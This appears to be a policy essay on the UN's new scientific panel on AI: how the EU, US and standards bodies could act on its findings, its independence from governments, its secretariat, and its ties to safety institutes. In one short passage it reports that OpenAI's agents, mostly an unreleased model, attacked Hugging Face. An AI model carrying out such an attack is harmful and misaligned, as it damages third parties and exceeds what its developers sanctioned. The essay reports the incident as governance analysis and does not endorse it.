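The EU has attached scientists to a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has appointed its own scientific panel of independent experts, which has no connection with the UN's and may have up to 60 members. The act requires members to publish their declarations of interest and to be independent of AI providers, so the UN Panel's four members from large technology companies could not serve on it.

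The EU panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. The panel has to give reasons, describe the facts and point to a particular model, so a general warning that AI agents are becoming harder to control would not be enough.

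The table shows who can start what.

| Who | What they can do | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's scientific panel | Send a qualified alert | The AI Office informs the AI Board, on which member states sit, and may then investigate |
| The EU's scientific panel | Make a reasoned request for information it needs | The Commission may demand the information from the company |
| National market regulators | Ask the Commission to use its powers over a model | The Commission may do so if their work requires it |
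| Companies that build products on someone else's model | Complain that its developer has broken the rules | The AI Office may look into it |
| The Commission, through the AI Office | Demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary | It may require safeguards or order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| The Commission | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company may challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice |

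For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Nearly every step in the table is discretionary, so the AI Office can decide not to act on an alert. This leaves the decision with officials who are accountable for it, as in food safety, but political pressure could stop an investigation. The EU panel's advantage over the UN's is that its alerts go to a named office with the power to find out whether the experts are right. The office can also appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, so the same scientists may raise a suspicion and then test it. This makes good use of scarce expertise, though an expert who has publicly voiced suspicion of a model may be slow to clear it.

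No qualified alert appears to have become public by late November 2026. The act's article on alerts does not require anyone to publish them, so the panel could have sent one in confidence. It would not be surprising if the panel had sent none, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face three weeks earlier. Even with its powers in force, the office might have struggled to act on an alert. The act does not apply to research and testing before a company places a model on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI could have argued that the act did not yet cover that model. The office could have replied that the company's released models might behave the same way, and asked for evidence about those. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, under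 which it promises to report serious incidents. The office has stronger powers over AI models than any other body, but it can do least before a model is released, when a warning would be most useful.

The UN Panel's findings can still reach EU institutions. EU experts could cite the Panel's brief on AI agents as the general case for concern and add evidence about one model, which they would have to supply themselves or get through the Commission.

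The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. It rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't say what officials should test for during those 30 days. A scientific panel could supply a list of dangerous abilities and sound ways to measure them, but the order doesn't make anyone responsible for requesting one. The government can still act when it wants to. Tanner and colleagues also mention that it put a hold on the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

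### Technical standards

A finding can also affect companies' behavior through a technical standard, a document that describes an agreed way of doing something. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, sorts standards by purpose into those that define terms, describe how to manage a process, set out how to measure or test a product, or let systems work together. Most are voluntary, but they become binding if a law refers to them.

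The main international forum for AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries send delegations with equal votes. The committee works on proposals from its members, so a national standards body would have to turn a Panel finding into a proposal and win enough support for it. For example, the Panel complains that countries have no comparable standards for evaluation. In response, Britain's standards body could propose a standard for logging and scoring tests of AI agents, and staff from the UK's AI Security Institute could help draft it using the Network's guidance.

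The process is slow, as Fort stresses, and the committee typically revises a standard only every five years. ISO and IEC also sell most of their standards, which makes the standards less useful to small regulators in poor countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is an alternative with a closer link to the Panel, because some ITU staff work in the Panel's secretariat. But critics say its procedures are not rigorous enough to keep out weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

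Fort compares three ways in which safety institutes could contribute.

| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
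| All countries on the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |

Fort recommends running the three options at once, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. Later events support her middle option. Two years after she suggested incident response as a subject for the United States and China, they chose an incident channel as one of their first practical projects. The interpretability example is less convincing, because Fort reports that NIST lists interpretability among the topics that still need basic research. A slow, global committee that standardised a method too early could keep countries using it for years after researchers had found a better one.

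The Panel could be most useful to standards bodies, by telling them which methods are mature. If it reported that independent laboratories get the same results from one way of testing AI agents but not from another, delegates would know which to write into a standard. The Panel could do this without recommending a policy or running any tests itself.

European standards bodies are writing standards to support the AI Act, and had approved the first from their joint AI committee by July 2026. Once the Commission recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A scientific finding that shaped the standard would then affect products across the EU, even though the scientists behind it have no power over companies.

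### Whether the Panel needs a decision-maker

A sceptic can make a good case that the Panel will change little because nobody has to respond to it. The Panel got an hour in Geneva, and the four points in the outline of the co-chairs' summary were general enough to fit almost any UN meeting on technology. Codex delegates asked for JECFA's advice on stevia and needed it to finish their work, whereas no government at the Global Dialogue was waiting for the Panel's answer to make a decision. The day before the meeting, the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa named the UN as the body that could deal with AI and asked, "will its Member States move?", according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

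The usual reply is that shared facts help in every forum. Fudan University describes the Panel's job as turning scattered research into a factual baseline that all countries can use. A delegate in Geneva, a regulator in Brussels and a negotiator in Shenzhen could then at least start from the same description of the problem. This sounds hopeful, but lawmakers' use of the Report, which has no decision-maker attached either, provides some evidence for it.

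Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that Chinese AI law now uses the Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, and that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, drew on the Report and the state's own study for its incident-reporting rules. Neither government had to use the Report. These are anonymous remarks from one meeting, and a legislature may borrow categories without being persuaded by the Report. But California's reporting rules are binding, so what they took from the Report affects what companies have to do.

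In both cases lawmakers already had the power and the intention to act, and the scientists gave them a way to describe the problem. The Report does not seem to have created the will to legislate. If the same is true of the Panel, it will not move a government that would rather wait, as the sceptic says. But it could still have a considerable effect on the AI Office, the standards committees and the officials setting up the incident channel, who all soon have to define an incident or choose a test.

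These bodies could use the Panel's findings more easily if it wrote some of them in that form. For example, its planned brief on governance instruments could explain how a regulator would detect that a safeguard had failed. The AI Office could then use that method to check a company's safeguards without waiting for agreement in the Global Dialogue.

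## How closely the Panel should be tied to governments and other bodies

Governments are more likely to use a report that they helped to produce. However, the states that founded the Panel decided against giving governments a vote on its text, like the one they have on the summaries of the UN's climate panel. They also left open how the Panel should work with safety institutes and industry forums.

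### Independence and political legitimacy

A scientific body is independent of states if no government can decide what it finds, and independent of the UN if UN officials cannot do so. Governments can influence findings by choosing the experts, setting the questions, commenting on drafts, approving the text, funding the body or threatening to close it down. A body may be well protected in some of these respects and exposed in others, so calling it "independent" is not very informative.

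A panel has political legitimacy when governments accept that its findings deserve attention, even findings they dislike. Oweke writes that governments grant this legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities, represent different national conditions and understand the politics of policymaking. Scientific credibility comes from sound methods and the freedom to report what governments would rather not hear.

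Suppose the Panel found that an AI tutor used in one country's schools harmed learning. If the education ministry had helped to write the finding, outsiders would wonder how much the ministry had softened it. If the ministry had taken no part, officials might reply that the scientists did not understand their schools.

The two aims conflict most over the report's text. If governments only suggest questions, they have a stake in the report without altering the answers. The food safety system works roughly this way.

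### How the climate and biodiversity bodies involve governments

States set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. Each has a plenary, a meeting of all member states, which sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and how reports are prepared. Governments also help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence and write the reports.

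Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The authors present each sentence, and discussion continues until no delegation objects. The authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support, and the long chapters do not go through this procedure. Governments therefore have more influence over what the summary emphasises than over the scientific findings. In 2014, for example, they removed figures grouping countries' emissions by income from the summary on cutting emissions, but the data stayed in the chapters.

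In return, a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it in later negotiations. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit the IPCC's assessments with providing the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. They also describe an international assessment of agricultural science that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. Several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the result, even though that assessment also had a plenary of governments. Taking part therefore does not guarantee that a government will accept the findings.

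Government approval takes up little of the IPCC's cycle, whose length is the usual objection to copying it for AI. Oweke puts that cycle at six to seven years and that of IPBES at about three. An IPCC approval session usually lasts only a week or two, and most of the remaining time is spent on drafting and review. The executive summary of the Panel's preliminary report is about three pages long, so governments could probably have approved it in a few days.

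A better reason for keeping governments out is the changes they would have made to the report. When everyone has to agree, one determined government can hold up a sentence. The United States opposed the appointment of the Panel's members, and its delegates could have blocked the warning that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI. Other governments would have wanted to remove other sentences. Oweke reports that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and the two countries that lead in AI are already rivals over it.

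### The control that states kept over the Panel

| | IPCC | IPBES | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Largely from governments' nominations | Largely from governments' nominations | The Secretary-General recommends people from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Choice of questions | Governments help to define them | Governments help to define them | The members choose, within their mandate |
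| Approval of the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments, in the plenary | The members |
| Rules of procedure | The plenary | The plenary | The members |
| Money | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | A trust fund | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Time to produce a main report | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |

The Panel is more independent of governments than either of the older bodies. It is also more independent in one respect than the UN's radiation committee, whose experts are nominated by 31 designated states. As UN "experts on mission", the Panel's members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. That promise matters because people who work for governments can serve on the Panel, although UN employees cannot.

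Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that nobody could tell whether states would filter the Panel's output. States seem not to have filtered the preliminary report. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its members had full discretion over the content.

States have a formal way to tell the Panel what they think. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly partly "to hear views". Governments will have another opportunity in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue are to hold consultations on which areas of AI governance deserve priority. The Panel could take questions from both the updates and the consultations without giving any government a say in the answers.

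Governments' strongest power over the Panel is the ability to end it. Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during a session that begins in September 2027. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives the members' term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, so governments could end the Panel's mandate well before that term expires. The first comprehensive report is due only a few months before the session, so members who want the Panel to survive will have a reason to avoid offending governments at that time. Nothing suggests that this has affected their work so far, but the Assembly could remove most of the incentive by renewing the mandate for a fixed period, such as six years.

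### What governments wanted in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Under their first full draft, of March 2025, the Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee and the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to do the scientific work. By June, negotiators had merged these two tiers into a single panel of 40.

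Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and more influence over who was nominated. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

Both positions are reasonable. Most developing countries have few AI researchers and no frontier companies, so a panel chosen on scientific reputation alone could easily have been made up mostly of people from a few rich countries. But governments that want to hide how they use AI to watch their citizens can influence the panel in the same ways as governments with good intentions.

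The richer countries won on the main point, so the resolution contains no such channel. The developing countries won some changes on membership. The June draft by the UN General Assembly asked for "due consideration" of nominations from member states "and other nominations". The final text mentions only those from member states, although the open call still let anyone apply. States also added that the Secretary-General should take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Another addition limits the Panel to two members from any one employer or other affiliation, such as a company or university.

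Both sides treated the matter as still open. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, said the bloc's "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for a compromise on its core priorities, the United Nations reported. Denmark's representative said the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first.

Developing countries probably got more from the seats than they would have from a loose link. A Ugandan scientist who helps to write a finding has more influence on it than a Ugandan diplomat who comments on the Panel's administration. However, she does not represent her government, so its ministers may still feel that no one listened to them.

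### The Oxford Martin proposal

During the talks, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Scientists would write the report, and a limited group of governments would approve it. They wrote the proposal for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford's Martin School and started from the March draft.

An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would be responsible for the scientific work. Nobody currently employed by a company or a government could join, nor could anyone who earned significant consulting fees from either. The Secretary-General would propose the members, who would serve renewable two-year terms. They would meet monthly and agree on the annual report by consensus. Where scientists disagreed, the report would include every credible position.

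Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, would supply the material. They would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Up to three experts in each group could have ties to industry. A member of the expert committee would chair each group, and an organisation with relevant experience would provide the vice-chair. Morse and colleagues suggested Britain's safety institute for the group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the wider network of institutes. Each group would publish a report, a six-month update, and extra papers on urgent topics.

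Governments would sit on a separate advisory council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. Each region would have three or four seats and the rest would be open, with an understanding that the leading AI countries would always be included. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Civil aviation and nuclear energy already have councils of this kind, with 36 and 35 member states.

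The voting rules were the most original part. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. In a council of 40 that is 27 votes, so a single government could not hold up a sentence, as one can at the IPCC. Two other councils, one for industry and one for civil society, could add footnotes if their members agreed unanimously.

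Because the final report would also need two-thirds approval, 14 states could block the whole report, just as they could protect the scientists' wording from 26 others. A minister's adviser might also mistake a government's objection in a footnote for a scientific doubt, and a dozen such notes would make a summary hard to read.

| Proposal | What states adopted |
|---|---|
| A council of 40 states approves the report | Not adopted |
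| Two-thirds votes and governments' dissenting footnotes | Not adopted |
| Scientists serve as individuals, from a list the Secretary-General proposes | Adopted, but with 40 members whom the whole Assembly appoints |
| No experts with current ties to industry or government | Not adopted; members disclose their interests |
| Four fixed working groups, with a safety institute as vice-chair of one | Not adopted; the Panel may set up groups as needed |
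| Industry and civil society councils | Not adopted; the Panel may consult outside experts informally |
| An annual report timed for the Global Dialogue | Adopted |
| Extra papers on urgent topics | Adopted, as thematic briefs |

Much of what states adopted was already in the March draft, so the table does not show that the proposal influenced them.

States were right to reject the council, because 27 governments could have rewritten a finding they disliked. But they also lost useful capacity, since the proposed body would have had 75 to 100 experts, including its working groups, while the actual Panel has 40 people to do all the work.

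### Rules the Panel has to write for itself

At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides what happens when experts disagree. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel and settled for a vague resolution, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to decide how to handle disagreements. He expects their choices before the first full annual report to determine whether governments treat the Panel as an authority.

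The Panel most urgently needs a rule for handling disagreement. It has not said how broad the "broad consensus" behind its preliminary report is. A finding that 30 members accept and ten think is wrong might be worded as confidently as one that all 40 accept. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel describes documenting disagreement as part of its job, yet its report obscures it. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views.

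The Panel could adopt the dissenting footnote from the Oxford proposal but let its own members use it instead of governments. For example, any five members could add a short note giving their reasons and evidence. A minority could then stay in the Panel without endorsing a claim it rejects, and the majority would not have to weaken the claim. Requiring five members would prevent one member from adding notes throughout the report.

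Thematic briefs need their own review rule. Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, because they are produced faster. Two outside reviewers with a week to comment would catch many mistakes without much delay.

### The secretariat

The Panel also depends on its UN staff. Oweke describes a UN system in which agencies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for shrinking donations. Some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates to the detriment of other agencies. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics and stay out of the substance of the Panel's work. They were also unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

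The resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including a working group of agencies that deal with AI, within existing resources. It doesn't name a specific office. In practice, the digital technologies office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. This arrangement is compatible with the resolution, but it gives the office a bigger role than Oweke says governments intended.

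The preliminary report credits 21 people in the secretariat. Nine belong to the digital technologies office, and they hold every post in coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The other nine were rapporteurs from five UN bodies, including three rapporteurs from UNESCO and two from the ITU.

The three drafters answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. This is sensible, but the report describes no similar arrangement for the rapporteurs. An ITU employee who helps with a passage on technical standards may sincerely believe that the ITU should set those standards. The Panel could extend the drafters' rule to the rapporteurs and publish which chapters each one worked on.

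Tucker and colleagues want to go further and put a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and the digital technologies office, which has its own AI policies to promote. They also propose pooled funding, so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. Complete separation would be expensive for a body with so little money, and it might only move the problem to another agency. A cheaper first step would be for the co-chairs to choose the head of the secretariat and assess that person's work.

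The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its FAQ that the secretariat gives "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. That goes beyond the purely administrative role governments had in mind. It is harmless if the requests really come from members, but experts who meet mostly online and know little about UN procedure may come to rely on the secretariat staff who know it.

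The Panel also has to keep its findings separate from the UN's advice. At the launch of the Panel's preliminary report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to a United Nations transcript. Unlike the Panel, he is entitled to give such advice, but readers do not always notice the difference. TecnoAndroid, an Italian news site, headlined its story on the September brief *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* ("AI agents, UN panel demands rules from governments at once"). The brief contains no such demand, but the story also reports Guterres's appeal for cooperation. The Panel might do better to launch its reports without him and let him respond the next day.

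### Four ways to work with institutes and forums: an analysis

Ties to safety institutes raise a similar problem, because the institutes belong to governments. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper by Pouget and colleagues lists ways to connect a UN panel with a separate scientific report, including written agreements, observer status, joint events and shared experts or staff. Similar links could connect the Panel with the institutes.

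The Panel relies mainly on the first of the four designs below. Nobody has tried the other three with this Panel, so the ratings are judgements based on its mandate and on how the institutes work.

| Design | Speed | Access to evidence | Independence | Countries without an institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite published work only | Slow, because the Panel waits for publication | Low | High | Can read the same papers, but have no way to ask for missing tests |
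| Named contact points | Fast for simple questions | Medium | High, if the Panel publishes the exchanges | Well served, if every country can name a contact |
| Institute staff in working groups | Fast while a report is being drafted | Medium to high | Medium | Poorly served, unless the Panel reserves places for them |
| Joint work programme with the Network | Slow to agree, faster once it is running | High | Low | Depends on who chooses the tests |

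If the Panel cites only published work, nobody can accuse it of making private deals. But it can overlook or misread that work, as it may have done with the British institute's study of cyberattacks.

Each institute would name one contact to answer the Panel's questions. A contact in London could have told the members what the cyberattack results implied and which later tests were about to be published. This could be arranged by email, without a treaty. The Frontier Model Forum and the OECD could name contacts too. The danger is that a helpful contact gradually becomes an unacknowledged author. The Panel can guard against this by publishing whom it asked and what they answered, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

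Institute staff in working groups would bring knowledge that seldom appears in papers, such as which tests are easy to game. They would still have to keep companies' secrets, so the gain in access would be smaller than it looks. They would also be assessing their colleagues' work. If four institute staff joined six Panel members, they would make up 40% of the group. Morse and colleagues limited experts with industry ties to three in a group of 15 to 20, or at most a fifth. The same limit would allow only one outsider to join six Panel members. Staff from the Forum's companies should not join at all, because the Panel already has members from the industry.

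A joint work programme would give the Panel what it most lacks, a way to get tests run. Its members and the Network could agree each year on the most important questions, the institutes could run the tests, and the Panel could assess the results. The Panel could also ask for tests that no institute would otherwise run, such as tests of whether safeguards work in Tigrinya. This is the best argument for close ties, and it means the closest design could in principle do the most for countries without an institute.

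In practice it would probably do less. The United States opposes the Panel but is a member of the Network, so it would have to agree to the programme. China, which is not a member, might see the Panel as joining a Western club. The Panel would also be judging tests it had helped choose, so its members might be reluctant to say that a test was badly designed.

The mandate clearly allows the first two designs, since the Panel may consult outside experts informally. It also allows working groups, but the resolution does not specify whether outsiders can be full members. Institute staff could safely attend as advisers. Giving them a say in the text would be harder to justify, because the Assembly chose 40 particular people to write it. The resolution does not mention joint programmes, and it limits the Panel to existing research, so the members would be wise to ask the Assembly before starting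 one.

The Panel should set up contact points now. It could then invite one or two institute staff to advise on its planned brief about governance instruments, a subject on which they have practical experience. It should put off the joint programme until more countries have institutes and the United States has dropped its opposition. In the meantime, it can publish a list of the tests it would most like to see, which any institute, university or company could run. This would give the Panel some of the benefits of a joint programme without having to negotiate one.

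### Contacts in countries without an institute

Contact points will favour countries with safety institutes unless the Panel works to include others. A ministry, university or regional body could also name a contact. The centres in the UN-supported network for building AI capacity would be a convenient place to start. These contacts could not supply evaluations of frontier models, but they could report how systems fail in local languages or which scams are spreading.

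The Global Observatory describes a more ambitious version, in which national bodies would assess AI risks in their own countries and the Panel would combine their results into a global picture. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in a similar way. National bodies know their own laws and conditions, and governments may take more responsibility for risks they have measured themselves.

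But such reports vary in quality, some arrive late or incomplete, and someone has to make sure that countries use the same methods. A government may also be reluctant to report that its own welfare agency uses a discriminatory system. The Panel could hardly manage this reporting alone, because it has no staff to follow up with 193 governments. The article's other suggestion is more practical. An existing observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, would collect the same data on as many countries as possible and publish it for the Panel and others to use. UNESCO's would suit this better, because nearly every country belongs to UNESCO.
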